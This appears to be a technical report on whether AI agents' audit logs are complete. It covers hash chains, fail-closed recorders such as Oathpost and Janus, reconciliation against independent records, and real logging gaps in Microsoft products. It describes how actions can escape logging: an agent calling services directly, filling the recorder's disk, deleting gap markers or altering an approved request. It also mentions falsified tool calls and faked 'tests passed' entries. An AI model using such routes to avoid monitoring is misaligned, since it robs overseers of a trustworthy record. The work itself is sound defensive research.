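The model assumes that the audited party never invents an action. This assumption is generous, since METR found falsified tool calls in some of the transcripts it received from OpenAI. The impossibility result still holds without this assumption, because a party that can also invent entries has more ways to produce the same log. But in that case an auditor could no longer use the agent's own entries alone to contradict a claim.

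An auditor who distrusts the whole firm cannot treat any of the three logs as independent, and so cannot support the March claim even if every entry matches.

A sound rule must never be wrong, which is a higher standard than most auditors apply. An auditor who accepts some risk of error can still use the agent's log as evidence. Suppose the auditor initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent sent an unapproved email, and an 80% chance that the log would show such an email. If the log shows none, the chance of a violation falls to about 2% (0.02 / 0.92). This drop depends on the 80% estimate, which the auditor cannot learn from the log. Verifying the chain against an outside checkpoint can rule out that someone deleted the entry later, but it cannot rule out that the harness never wrote it.

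### Why refuting a claim takes less evidence

If the server's log is complete, the email of 6 March contradicts the claim, because the records are consistent only with that email having been sent without permission.

To support the claim, the auditor would have to match every delivery in March to a permission and show that no email could leave the firm without passing the gateway. Zhao and colleagues stress that their conditions are necessary but not sufficient. Even an independent gateway log would miss any email the agent sent another way.

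The wording of the firm's policy also affects how easily an auditor can refute a claim. If P-7 simply prohibited emails to the press, the auditor wouldn't need the server's log, because the agent's entry and the gateway's delivery record would be enough.

Zhao and colleagues have not yet tested how well auditors do with this method. They suggest planting known violations in complete records, then deleting fields or whole records and re-signing the shortened log. The test would count correct verdicts and false accusations, and measure how long each check takes.

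### The fourth email

In another part of the teaching case, the firm hands over an agent log with a valid hash chain and signatures. The log records three external emails with attachments, but the mail gateway's log records four from the agent's account. The authorization server holds no permission for the fourth.

Zhao and colleagues give three explanations, only two of which involve the agent, so we can't conclude that the agent sent an unapproved email and that the firm hid it.

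| What may have happened | Is the agent's log missing an entry? | Did the agent break P-7? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sent the email by a route that the harness doesn't log | Yes | Yes, if the server's log is complete |
| The agent sent it in the usual way, but the log dropped the entry | Yes | Yes, if the server's log is complete |
| A person sent it from the same account | No | No, because P-7 covers only the agent's emails |

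The auditor can conclude that a fourth email with an attachment went from this account to an outside address, and that the agent's log doesn't list everything the account sent. This evidence doesn't establish that the agent sent the email, that the firm deleted anything or that the log is 75% complete. The auditor therefore classifies the fourth email as "undecidable", because a person may have sent it, in which case the log contains all three of the agent's emails and is 100% complete.

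The missing entry helps the firm. If the agent's log had contained the fourth email, the auditor would have known who sent it, and the missing permission would have contradicted the claim, as it did for the email of 6 March. Under these rules, a firm can change a finding from "contradicted" to "undecidable" by losing the entry that shows who sent an email.

Zhao and colleagues suggest having the gateway record which client program sent each email. Giving the agent an account that no person can use would also work. Either measure has to be in place before the email goes out. An outside checkpoint would help only if the log dropped the entry after the checkpoint had covered it.

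### Claims that a sealed log accounts for every action

Several designs nevertheless present a hash chain or a Merkle tree as evidence of completeness. *AIVS* (Stone, 2026), an individual draft submitted to the IETF, defines a file that contains an agent's hash-chained log and a script to verify it. Stone writes that anyone can use this file to verify that "Every action in the session is accounted for and unmodified".

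Stone defines completeness much more narrowly, to mean that nobody has inserted actions into the chain or deleted them from it, which is the same as integrity. AIVS also makes signatures optional, and an unsigned chain can be rewritten.

An AIVS log that verifies may still have been modified, because each hash covers seven fields, including the tool's name, the time and the cost, but not the inputs or outputs. Stone left them out so that operators can redact inputs and shorten outputs without breaking the chain. Someone could therefore change the recipient of a logged email, and the file would still verify.

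Stone's first draft, from March 2026, made the same claim about every action. In April, Stone added a warning that the file is only as trustworthy as the software that produced the log, and advised operators to isolate the logging process from the agent. The September draft keeps both the warning and the original claim.

The developers of PunkGo, an open-source tool that stores agents' actions in a Merkle tree, make a similar argument for consistency proofs. They ask whether a log captured all 47 of an agent's tool calls, and answer that a consistency proof between a version with 42 entries and one with 47 shows that nobody removed or reordered the first 42 and that five more followed. They call this completeness, but the proof would be identical if the agent had made 48 calls and the logger had missed one.

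A different kind of check compares entries with each other. Kamimura (2026), in *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT*, proposes that a system log each request to generate content before any safety check begins, and later log exactly one outcome for it. This gives a "completeness invariant":

$$\text{attempts} = \text{refusals} + \text{generations} + \text{errors}$$

If a log contains 1,000 attempts, 30 refusals, 965 generations and 4 errors, one attempt has no outcome, and the auditor can ask what happened to it. The auditor also has to match each attempt to its outcome, since an attempt with two outcomes could cancel out an attempt with none in the totals. This check is useful because a provider that wants to hide a harmful image has to leave out both the request and the outcome. If it does, the remaining attempts and outcomes still match. Kamimura acknowledges that the check cannot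 detect an attempt the system never logged.

The most defensible claim of completeness is about the recorder rather than the chain. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) describes K-Veritas, a system in which a recording hook, software that captures designated actions, "ensures completeness by construction". Instructing an agent to log its own actions does not ensure completeness, because a bug or a compromised operator could cause an action to go unrecorded.

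This claim does not contradict the impossibility proof. If every action must pass through a recorder that the audited party does not control, and the recorder never misses one, the sealed log is complete for those actions. Shaw's service takes a related approach by storing the record before it allows the action. But an auditor cannot tell from the hashes whether every action passed through the recorder. The auditor has to check the system's design, for instance whether the agent can reach the mail server directly and whether the operator can switch the recorder off.

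### Consecutive numbers

Numbering the entries is one reply to the impossibility argument, but it works poorly when the harness assigns the numbers. A jump from entry 56 to entry 58 shows that something is missing. If the harness never logs the action after entry 56, however, it gives 57 to the next action it logs, which leaves no gap.

*HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stronger version, in which recorders outside the agents' control assign the numbers. The recorders cover five channels: model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, writes to memory and delegation. Each recorder numbers its channel's entries consecutively and publishes checkpoints. If someone later removes an entry, the gap in the numbering shows, even if that person controls part of the logging system.

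A missing entry leaves a gap in the numbering that becomes visible only when the next entry arrives, so a missing final entry can go unnoticed. An action that bypasses all five recording points never receives a number and leaves no gap. Sardianos and colleagues therefore want operators to list the channels that have no recorder before claiming that a log is complete. Their paper describes an architecture rather than a working system.

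Theodoro used simulations to measure how much unnumbered actions can distort an estimate of the total number of actions. A gateway numbered each action that passed through it, some of the numbered records then disappeared, and a program estimated the total from the gaps. When records disappeared independently of one another, the program's 95% intervals contained the true number in 94.4% of trials. When 5% of actions bypassed the gateway, the intervals contained it in only 0.2%. The intervals averaged about 26 actions wide in both cases, so their width did not reveal the error.

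Sequence numbers are most useful when the service the agent acts on assigns them. If the mail gateway returned a sequence number for each email from the agent's account, the agent's log would have to contain those numbers. An auditor who found 1, 2 and 4 in the log would know, without seeing the gateway's log, that the account had also sent email 3. The auditor would still have to find out who sent it.

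### More frequent anchoring

Another remedy is to anchor the log more often. For systems that need high assurance, Kamimura recommends registering events within seconds and with several services. This leaves less time to rewrite the log and fewer recent entries vulnerable to truncation.

Frequent anchoring also gives the operator less time to learn which entries it would want to delete. With daily checkpoints, a firm can wait until the evening to see whether anyone complains about an email before it deletes the entry, but with a checkpoint every ten seconds it has to decide almost immediately.

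Software can filter out events before they are logged. If the harness skips the entry for every email to a press address, the firm never needs to rewrite the log to hide those emails. A logger that crashes before writing an entry also leaves a gap, but unintentionally. Even checkpoints taken every millisecond would cover only the entries that exist.

### Treating a missing entry as a breach

A contract can also require the firm to log every external email and treat any missing entry as a breach, whether or not anyone had approved the email. The firm would then no longer benefit from losing the entry for the fourth email. It would also bear the risk created by uncertainty, which it can reduce more easily than any other party.

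Such a rule needs a clear statement of what the operator promised to log. Sardianos and colleagues suggest that the operator publish a signed profile before the system starts, listing the channels it records and the known channels it does not. A court could then distinguish evidence that has gone missing from evidence the operator never promised to collect.

Figuera points out that an owner who sees an empty log cannot tell whether the agent did nothing or acted where no participating service could record it. As a partial remedy, Figuera sketches heartbeats, which are signed receipts that chosen services would send at fixed intervals even when the agent hasn't called them. A missing heartbeat would suggest that someone was suppressing receipts. But the operator might also be able to block the heartbeats, and a heartbeat from one service gives no information about calls to others.

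When discovery is unlikely, the penalty must be very large to deter a firm from hiding entries. If a firm gains $50,000 by hiding an email and has a 5% chance of being caught, the penalty must exceed $1 million for the firm to expect a loss. Now suppose an honest firm sends 10,000 emails a month and loses 0.1% of its log entries to crashes. It commits ten breaches a month, and at the same 5% rate, others will discover about one every two months on average. The same penalty would cost it about $6 million a year.

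It would be fairer to penalize the firm lightly for gaps it finds and reports itself, and much more heavily for gaps that others find. Others can find gaps only if they have a record of the same emails written by someone other than the firm.

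## Recording every action before it takes effect

Much logging software writes an entry only after the action has taken place. A failure between the two leaves the action unrecorded. Operators can prevent many of these losses by reversing the order, so that no action starts until its entry is saved to disk.

### How entries get lost

An entry written before its action can still be lost in a power cut, because the operating system usually keeps the data in memory and copies it to disk later. To prevent this, the program has to request a flush, which forces the data onto the disk before the program continues.

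Flushing is slow, so some databases let operators skip the wait. With its asynchronous commit setting, PostgreSQL reports a write as finished before flushing it. Shaw notes that a crash in the next few hundred milliseconds can erase data the database has already confirmed.

Processes that write to the same log at once can destroy each other's entries. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, measured losses of 9.66% of entries with two simultaneous writers and 31.32% with eight. The usual protection is a lock that lets only one process write at a time.

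Many products send log entries through telemetry systems, which are built to monitor performance and can still do so after losing some data. According to Shaw, Open Policy Agent, which checks requests against rules, keeps its decision logs in memory and drops the oldest when it reaches its limit. Shaw also cites a language model gateway whose first audit queue silently lost data in production. Telemetry systems may also save only a sample of entries. A 10% sample is enough to estimate an agent's average response time, but it gives an investigator only a 10% chance of finding a particular refund.

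Other entries are missing because the action took a route that isn't logged. An agent with command-line access may be able to call a payment service directly instead of using the tool that the harness logs. In commercial products, an entire feature can go unlogged.

### Gaps in commercial products

In September 2024, Microsoft lost part of the security logs for several cloud services, including Entra, which handles employees' sign-ins. Digitpatrox's *Microsoft warns it lost some customer’s security logs for a month* quotes the company's explanation. A change to the logging service made the program that uploads log data get stuck. The program kept collecting entries and saving them locally, but where local storage filled up, it overwrote the oldest ones. A restart let uploads resume but could not recover the overwritten entries. Some services had problems until 3 October.

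Microsoft detected the fault after three days but took another two weeks to introduce a partial workaround, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers’ cloud security logs*. The company said it had notified every affected customer, but Cybersecurity Dive reported that security researcher Kevin Beaumont knew of two that had received no notice.

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's documents, could read a file without the audit log recording it, even when nothing had crashed. In July 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio asked Copilot to summarise a file without linking to it, and the log did not show that Copilot had read the file. Korman had first noticed the problem by chance, so ordinary requests had probably caused gaps too. According to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*, another researcher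 had reported the fault a year earlier. Microsoft fixed it in August but told Korman it did not plan to inform customers.

*Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (Redmond, 2025) describes the fault as missing file data, and heise online's *AI assistant* reports that Copilot wrote an empty entry. The log could therefore have contained an entry for every conversation without showing who had read which document.

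Software can also fail to write log entries that its documentation lists. For *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026), Datadog Security Labs changed the settings of a test agent in Microsoft's agent-building tool, waited 24 hours and searched the log. Four kinds of change that Microsoft listed as logged had left no entry. Someone with editing rights could have removed an agent's login requirement, switched off its detailed conversation log, published the new version and extracted its data anonymously. Microsoft fixed all four logging gaps by October 2025. In November, Datadog found that logging had become unreliable again for two of them, and in March 2026 Microsoft's engineers said they could not reproduce the problem. Operators therefore need to repeat such tests even after a logger has passed.

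Sometimes an audit log omits a whole product. In March 2026, Anthropic was warning business customers that its audit logs, compliance interface and data exports did not capture activity in Cowork, an agent product, and advising them not to enable it for regulated work. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announces a beta that closes this gap, though it excludes Claude Code on the web and sessions run on Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's AI platforms. Customers who know about these exclusions can block those routes or log them separately.

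Customers can also lose entries through their own settings. SANS's *What Your M365 Logs Are Not Telling You* (2026) estimates that by default OfficeActivity, one source of Microsoft 365 log data, covers about 40% of the activity in the main audit log. Nothing in the OfficeActivity data shows that the rest is missing.

### Writing the entry first

A gateway can prevent the losses that come from crashes and delayed writes by handling each request in four steps:

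1. The agent sends the request to the gateway, which alone holds the credentials needed to carry it out.
2. The gateway writes an entry with the full request and flushes it to disk.
3. Only after the flush succeeds does the gateway approve the request or carry it out.
4. If the write or the flush fails, the gateway refuses the request.

Engineers call such a recorder fail-closed. The credentials in step 1 matter because they prevent actions from bypassing the gateway. If the harness also had the mail server's password, a script could send email without the gateway. When only the gateway has the password, a script must make 25 requests to send 25 emails, which leaves 25 entries.

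*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) explains why step 2 has to come before step 3. If the gateway answers first, the action can begin while the only evidence of it is still in memory, and a crash at that moment erases the evidence. No queue or cryptographic proof can remove this interval. With each decision, Beshane's prototype returns a signed receipt that states whether the entry has reached the disk. A client who keeps the receipt can later demand the matching entry from the operator.

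The operating system or the disk may report that flushed data is safe when it isn't. *Janus* (Arslan, 2026) describes a recorder that makes an agent's actions wait for their log entries, and acknowledges that some of its speed tests used a virtual disk that may confirm a flush it never carried out.

The entry must also fix the exact action the agent will take. While designing an experiment, Arslan discovered that an agent waiting for approval in Janus could change its request and the approval would still count. A person's approval of 100 could become an approval of 1,000,000. Janus had passed all its own checks before then.

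### What happened when Shaw broke the system

Shaw tested a fail-closed recorder more thoroughly than anyone else cited here. The recorder belongs to Oathpost, Shaw's approval service for tool calls, which saves each decision to its hash chain in PostgreSQL before it answers and returns an error if it can't. Shaw defines a complete record by five properties:

- **Answer recorded:** if a client received a decision, the log has exactly one entry for it, with the same outcome.
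- **Single record:** no request has more than one decision entry.
- **No phantom record:** every decision entry belongs to a request that a client sent.
- **Chain intact:** the entries' numbers have no gaps, and every hash is correct.
- **Fail mode honoured:** a call that must fail closed runs only after a recorded approval. A call that may run without a decision leaves either a decision entry or a gap marker, an entry that records that it ran without one.

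The 13 types of fault included crashing or freezing the database, cutting or slowing its network connection, filling its storage and killing Oathpost itself. Others disabled the policy engine, which evaluates the rules, or the cache, which holds counters such as how often an agent has called a tool. Shaw ran each fault five times and added five runs without a fault, for 70 runs in total. Each run sent about 30 requests per second for 75 seconds. In most runs, the fault lasted 20 seconds. The test client kept its own list of answers, which Shaw compared with the log after each run.

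| What the client received | Requests | Requests with a decision entry |
|---|---|---|
| A decision | 125,112 | 125,112 |
| A refusal because of an error | 29,166 | 1 |
| No answer | 1,668 | 287 |
| Total | 155,946 | 125,400 |

The log contained every returned decision, each entry matched a different request, and all 70 chains passed verification. The service usually recovered within about a second after a fault ended, and the slowest recoveries took five seconds.

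A comparison that finds no losses might be unable to detect them. To test this, Shaw repeated the database crash with asynchronous commit, so that Oathpost answered before its entries were safely on disk. Over five runs, the log lost seven decisions that clients had already received, at least one in each run. All five chains still verified because the missing entries were the newest, but the comparison with the client's list caught all seven.

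According to Shaw, zero losses among 125,112 decisions don't establish an error rate below about one in 40,000, because the danger is concentrated in the few hundred milliseconds around each fault. Most kinds of fault occurred only five times each, and five faults without a loss are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a chance of loss as high as 45% per fault. The design is a better reason to expect few losses, since Oathpost doesn't create an answer until the database has confirmed the entry.

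The study has other limits. Shaw built both the service and the test, ran everything on one laptop and did not test the service in a power cut. In the tests, Shaw also assumed that every action passes through Oathpost.

### Recorded decisions that nobody carried out

The 287 unanswered requests with an entry reached Oathpost, which saved a decision for each but could not deliver it in time. In some cases the client had given up waiting, and in others Shaw had killed the service just after it saved the entry. For the one refused request with an entry, the database saved the decision as it crashed, but Oathpost never received the confirmation and returned an error.

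A further 4,548 decisions, or 3.6% of those that clients received, arrived more than two seconds after the request. Oathpost's standard client library stops waiting after two seconds. Nearly half of these late decisions came from runs with a broken cache, because Oathpost waited until each attempt to reach the cache timed out.

If the client fails closed, it doesn't carry out any of these calls. The log can therefore contain an approval for a refund that nobody paid, and an auditor who adds up the approved refunds will overstate the total. Fail-closed recording protects completeness but weakens occurrence. This is a good trade-off for most audits, because an auditor can investigate a doubtful entry but not a missing one.

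Recording the result of each action in a second entry makes the doubtful cases easier to find. If an approved refund has no recorded result, the auditor can ask the payment company whether it paid. The auditor can't tell from the log alone, since a crash just before the payment leaves the same entries as a crash just after it.

Retrying the refund is risky for the same reason, unless the payment company can recognise a repeated request by its identifier. According to Arslan, Janus assigns such identifiers but its proxy does not pass them on, so a service that crashes at the wrong moment may receive a call twice.

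Shaw suggests that clients send their deadline with each request, so that Oathpost can refuse if the deadline passes before it saves the decision. This would remove most late decisions but could not remove every mismatch, because no protocol can save an entry and deliver the answer as a single step over an unreliable network.

### The cost in speed

Oathpost handled a median of 58.5 decisions per second for one customer while answering 99% of requests within half a second. Over five repetitions, the rate ranged from 19.4 to 63.9 decisions per second. If each agent makes one tool call every ten seconds and the calls are evenly spread, the median rate would support about 585 agents.

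The limit comes mainly from the hash chain. Each entry depends on the hash of the previous one, so Oathpost locks a customer's chain while it adds an entry. The lock lasts about 13 milliseconds, which allows roughly 77 entries per second. The flush takes only about 2.5 of those milliseconds. Shaw estimates that exchanges with the database take another 4.5 and attributes the rest mainly to preparing and hashing the entry.

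Asynchronous commit, which risks losing decisions, brought no measurable benefit on this machine at the same response time. The median rose to 59.6 decisions per second, but this increase was well within the variation between repetitions.

The distance to the database had a much larger effect. With 50 milliseconds of delay added in each direction, Oathpost delivered only about one decision per second. Separate customers have separate chains and don't wait for each other, so four customers together completed about 3.1 times as many decisions as one. To raise the limit for a single large customer, Shaw suggests letting several entries share a flush, or splitting the customer's log into several chains and joining them with a Merkle tree.

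In Beshane's prototype, flushing entries to disk causes almost all of the slowdown. The prototype handled 27,193 requests per second without waiting for the disk and about 242 when it flushed every entry, and its median response time rose from 0.14 to 16 milliseconds. A flush takes a few milliseconds in both systems, but Beshane's prototype does little besides write to a local file. The delay in either system is small for an agent that waits seconds for its model to respond.

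*Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) compares agent software with and without fail-closed recording. According to Shaw's summary, Xu's most protective configuration completed about one seventh as much work as the one that let actions run whether or not they were recorded. The reduction in completed work therefore varies widely between designs, and an operator should measure it under its own load.

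### Holding the action itself

Oathpost relies on the client to follow its decision on whether an action is allowed, whereas Janus can hold the action itself. When an agent uses tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, a proxy holds each call that has an outside effect until its log entry is on disk, and never forwards a call that Janus has refused.

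Janus also offers a library that runs inside the agent's software, but this version can't stop a client that ignores a refusal. Arslan points out that the log would then contain the refusal, and only the payment's own record would show that the agent had paid anyway. A buyer should therefore ask which version an operator uses.

Arslan killed and restarted the Janus log writer 81,033 times over 72 hours and found no integrity violations. But when Arslan killed the main writer while it was working and switched to a backup copy, one in 40 confirmed entries was missing, and the log still passed verification. An operator that plans to switch to a backup in an emergency should allow an action only after the backup also has the entry.

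Tracekit, another recorder that Shaw discusses, can confirm an entry either before or after the flush. Its developers killed it 30 times in each mode and lost no entries, but they acknowledge that this test can't reveal losses from delayed flushing. When a program dies, the operating system still saves the data it has accepted from that program, so testing for those losses would require crashing the whole machine or cutting its power.

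### Refusing or leaving a gap marker

If a recorder fails, the operator can either stop the agent's actions or let them run and leave gap markers for the missing records. In Oathpost, the client library writes the marker to a local file and flushes it to disk before the call runs, then sends it to the operator later.

Shaw compared the two policies in 20 runs with 17,810 calls. In the runs with a fault, the library refused 364 of the 6,163 calls that had to fail closed, and ran none of them without a recorded approval. All 5,647 calls that could fail open ran, 103 of them with only a gap marker. Another 65 had both a gap marker and a decision entry, because the decision came after the library had stopped waiting. An auditor who adds gap markers and decision entries together would count those 65 calls twice.

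Refusal is the better policy for actions that are hard to undo. A late refund does less harm than an unexplained one, which may leave the firm unable to answer a complaint. Letting actions run while the recorder is down also lets an attacker disable it and then act without being logged. An agent that can fill the recorder's disk could stop its own logging. The gap markers might still reveal this, but they are stored on the client's machine, where the agent may be able to delete them. Shaw did not test whether the markers survive a client crash.

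However, a fail-closed recorder can stop all work when it breaks, and an attacker can exploit that too. If Microsoft's sign-in service had refused every user whose entry could not be uploaded during the 2024 failure, it would have locked out customers, possibly for days. A gap marker with the number of overwritten entries would have been far less disruptive and would have shown customers how much they had lost.

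Developers disagree about whether recording should hold up an agent's actions by default. Arslan quotes a requirement from the description of NovaFabric, another recorder, that recording "must never stall or fail the agent". According to Shaw, the latest version of Sharif's log format requires an entry before any high-risk action, while another IETF draft recommends that software that only observes an agent generally let actions continue.

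The best solution is probably to decide for each type of action whether it should fail closed, which Tracekit allows. Payments, external emails, deletions and permission changes should fail closed. Searches of internal files can run with a gap marker, as can actions that would be dangerous to delay. Auditors should check the actual settings, because Oathpost lets calls run unless the operator has set them to fail closed.

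A gap marker can serve as an action's entry if it contains the action and its arguments, but not if it records only a ten-minute failure, because nobody knows how many actions took place in that time.

### A gateway in secure hardware

These designs still depend on the operator to run the recorder unmodified. Shaw assumes an honest operator, and Beshane excludes an administrator who replaces the code, the keys and the logs together. The attested gateway that Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest would expose an operator that changes the code to skip certain entries.

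An attested gateway would run in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that even the machine's administrator should be unable to read or alter. When the gateway starts, the processor computes a hash of its code and signs that hash with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. An auditor can compare the hash with the published program's hash. The gateway can also create its own signing key inside the protected area and have the processor sign the matching public key together with the hash. A valid signature on a log entry then shows that this program wrote it.

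The firm could then host the gateway without being able to secretly change what the gateway records. That would bring the log close to the independent record that Zhao and colleagues require, even though the machine is in the firm's own building.

An auditor would still have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the protection, which researchers have broken several times in earlier processors. The published program could contain a bug, or a settings file that the hash doesn't cover could make the program ignore certain addresses. The operator would still control the disk and the power supply and could restart the gateway with an old copy of the log, so outside checkpoints would remain necessary.

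Attestation also identifies only the program, not the traffic that reaches it. Emails could still bypass the gateway unless the mail server accepted only requests signed with the gateway's key. Arslan describes a similar design, Proof of Execution, which works only if the component that carries out an action has credentials that nobody else has. An auditor can inspect the mail server's settings on the day of a visit, but needs the server's own record of sent mail to find out whether any email bypassed the gateway earlier in the month.

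## Measuring completeness against an independent record

With the mail server's own list of sent messages, an auditor can check the agent's log message by message. This comparison, known as reconciliation, produces a measured completeness figure. It has five steps:

1. Choose an independent record, which is an account of the same events by a component that the audited party doesn't control.
2. Restrict both records to the same agent, class of event and period.
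3. Match the entries that describe the same event.
4. Look for unmatched entries in both directions. An event that appears only in the independent record is probably missing from the log, and an entry that appears only in the log may describe something that never happened.
5. Investigate the unmatched entries, and correct the counts where there is evidence for doing so.

Zhao and colleagues recommend that operators routinely compare the log with an independent record, with a named second writer for every class of consequential action. An operator that compares the two records every night will notice a broken logger the next morning, rather than after a complaint, when months of entries may be missing.

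### A worked example

Suppose the agent's log records 950 external emails for March and the mail gateway's log records 1,000. The auditor finds 940 emails that appear in both logs.

| | In the gateway's log | Not in the gateway's log |
|---|---|---|
| In the agent's log | 940 | 10 |
| Not in the agent's log | 60 | Unknown |

Completeness is the share of the gateway's emails that the agent's log contains. Occurrence is the share of the agent's entries that the gateway confirms:

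$$\text{completeness} = \frac{940}{1000} = 94\% \qquad\qquad \text{occurrence} = \frac{940}{950} \approx 98.9\%$$

Comparing totals requires no matching, but the result, 950 divided by 1,000 or 95%, is too high because it includes the ten unconfirmed entries as if they recorded ten of the missing emails.

Suppose the auditor then investigates and finds that a person sent 12 of the 60 missing emails from the agent's account, which puts them out of scope. Eight others have entries in the agent's log, but a fault garbled their identifiers, so those entries were among the ten unconfirmed ones. The auditor now has 948 matches among 988 emails, with 40 still missing, which makes completeness 96.0% and occurrence 99.8%.

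Both corrections raised the completeness figure because investigating only the mismatches can reveal matches that the software missed, but not pairs it matched wrongly. It is therefore worth checking a random sample of the 940 matches too, and reporting the original 94% next to the corrected figure.

### Choosing the second record

The right record depends on the event and on whom the auditor doubts.

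| Event | Possible second record | Who usually controls it | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| External email | Mail gateway's delivery log | The operator's IT department | Emails sent by another route |
| External email | Recipient's mail server | The recipient | Emails to anyone else |
| Refund | Payment company's transaction list | The payment company | Which agent asked for it, if several share a key |
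| Tool call proposed by the model | Model provider's stored copy | The provider | Whether the harness carried it out |
| Program started or file changed | Monitor in the operating system | The operator or a cloud host | Effects on other machines |

The best independent record is often one that another company keeps for its own purposes. For example, a payment company has a good reason to record every refund, because its accounts won't balance if it loses track of any.

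A second copy of the same data can't be used to measure completeness. If a monitoring dashboard gets its data from the harness's log, any action missing from the log will also be missing from the dashboard, and the two will still agree. Before comparing any numbers, the auditor should trace each record back to the component that first observed the event.

### Matching by identifier and by content

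The most reliable way to match entries is a shared identifier. The harness gives each action a unique number and sends it with the request, and both the harness and the gateway log it. In the teaching case, the agent's entry for one email, `tx-31`, lacks this identifier, and Zhao and colleagues advise the firm to log it for every email sent.

Software that expects one event per identifier will miscount when several events share one, such as three attempts at the same refund or 25 refunds from one script. A matching identifier also doesn't prove that the entries agree. If the log has a refund of 40 dollars and the payment company has one of 400 under the same identifier, the event is in the log but its entry is wrong. The auditor therefore has to compare the important fields of each matched pair.

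Without a shared identifier, the auditor can match log entries to deliveries by details such as the recipient, the attachment's hash and the approximate time. This can produce false matches. For example, if the agent sends a client the same reminder twice but the log has only one entry, a program may match both deliveries to that entry and miss the gap. Allowing each entry to match only one delivery prevents this. Widening the time window also produces more false matches, while narrowing it leaves more true pairs unmatched.

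Formatting often causes false mismatches. Dai and colleagues encountered this with opencode, a coding agent that keeps its log in a database. Exporting the database as text escaped special characters twice, so a program that searched the exports as plain text reported 7 to 36 missing messages in each of 28 unaltered logs. After the researchers decoded the exports, no messages were missing. A completeness figure from the first comparison would have been far too low. Such matching errors also distort statistical estimates of what both records missed.

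A sensible procedure is to match entries by identifier first, then match the remaining entries by content, and report how many matches each method produced.

### What agent software records

Dai and colleagues' benchmark, *Hearsay*, tests reconciliation on real agent software. They first audited sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, and found that none keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework. Three keep an append-only log, but the framework writes it, in one case with a checksum. The other thirteen keep no such log.

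A language model did the audit and had to quote a file and line for each verdict. A model from a second vendor gave the same verdict on 15 of the 16 frameworks and also found none that met the standard. People rechecked a sample of the audit's other verdicts, but none of those on this question. The audit excluded products without public source code, such as Claude Code. An operator may also have an independent record elsewhere, for instance at its mail gateway.

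The 28 false logs with valid hash chains came from one of these harnesses, aider. In 14 runs, aider left one of the model's replies out of the log. In the other 14, it added a claim the model never made, that every test had passed. Comparing the logs with an independent record exposed the falsehood in all 28.

### How well readers detect changes

A careful reader might notice changes to a log without a second record to compare it with. To test this, Dai and colleagues took 115 logs of coding tasks and made a copy of each with one entry removed, added or edited. They refined the changes until a language model that saw both versions side by side could not identify the altered one significantly more often than chance. Each reader in the main test then saw only one version and judged whether someone had altered it.

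| Reader | Altered logs called altered | Clean logs called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Gemini correctly identified 85% of the altered logs, but it also called many clean logs altered. The difference between the two rates is 43.5 percentage points, the same as Claude's. The human participants were volunteers from the researchers' institution, so professional auditors might do better.

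Omissions were especially hard to detect. When asked directly whether the logs from the aider test were faithful, Claude rejected 7 of the 14 that were missing a reply, but also 5 of 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek rejected 8 of the 14 incomplete logs and 11 of 14 faithful ones. Claude rejected all 14 logs that contained the invented statement. DeepSeek rejected 11 of them, the same number as for the faithful logs.

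The logs were still useful for diagnosis, since the three models identified the software fault that the agent was working on in 74% to 91% of runs. But the models overestimated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, the share of their citations that rested on more than the agent's own words under the study's rules.

Newer models will probably notice more inconsistencies. However, if someone removes an entry cleanly, the log may contain no inconsistency to notice.

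### A second record at two boundaries

Every harness has to exchange messages with a model and act on its environment, so Dai and colleagues placed a recorder at each point. A proxy saves every request to the model and every reply, and a monitor logs every program that starts and every file that changes in the environment. Software outside the harness writes both streams to a hash-chained database, and a public service timestamps the newest entry.

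A program then compares the text of the messages in the two records. A message found only in the independent record was omitted from the harness's log, and a message found only in the harness's log was added or altered. Each log format needs its own rule of 15 to 26 lines to split the log into messages, and most formats also need exemptions for text that the harness legitimately writes itself.

The tests used five coding harnesses and fourteen tasks. Each altered log contained one change.

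| Logs tested | Altered logs found | Clean logs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Logs used to develop the rules, with the originals at hand | 98 of 115 | Not measured |
| New logs, with some exemptions added after reading them | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
| New logs from three harnesses, with all rules fixed first | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| New logs from the other two harnesses, with the same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

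In the second row, the program read each log alone, as an auditor would have to, and found 43 of 44 omissions, 38 of 43 additions and all 28 alterations. In the first row, it could compare each changed log with its original but found fewer changes, mainly because it searched one harness's logs only for omissions.

These detection rates measure how often the comparison detects one changed entry. They are not completeness figures, because they do not indicate how many of an agent's actions a typical log contains.

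The environment monitor's record was needed when the harness also gave the model false results. In 11 runs, a test failed but the harness reported a pass to both the model and its own log, so the proxy recorded the same false result. The monitor had recorded the test program's exit code, which indicates success or failure. The exit codes exposed all 11 false results, with no false alarms in 14 control runs.

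Keeping the second record through the proxy added a median delay of about one millisecond per call, and the database took up 2.78 times as much space as the harnesses' logs. More efficient storage could reduce that to about 1.08 times.

### False alarms and exemptions

The second row of that table has only one false alarm because Dai and colleagues added exemptions after reading the logs. With only the exemptions they had named beforehand, the program wrongly flagged 37 of the 115 clean logs, or 32%.

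Most of these false alarms had the same harmless cause. When a run ends, the harness may log the output of its last tool call without sending it to the model, so it never passes through the proxy. The researchers had exempted this output for one log format and then extended the exemption to two more. Extending it was reasonable, but anyone can reduce false alarms to nearly zero by exempting whatever triggered them. The result of 0 of 84 is much better evidence because the rules were fixed first. Including the two harnesses added later makes it 0 of 140, which is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 2%.

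A program that never flags anything would also produce no false alarms. To check that the program could detect mismatches, the researchers compared 199 clean logs with the independent records of different tasks, and the program flagged all 199.

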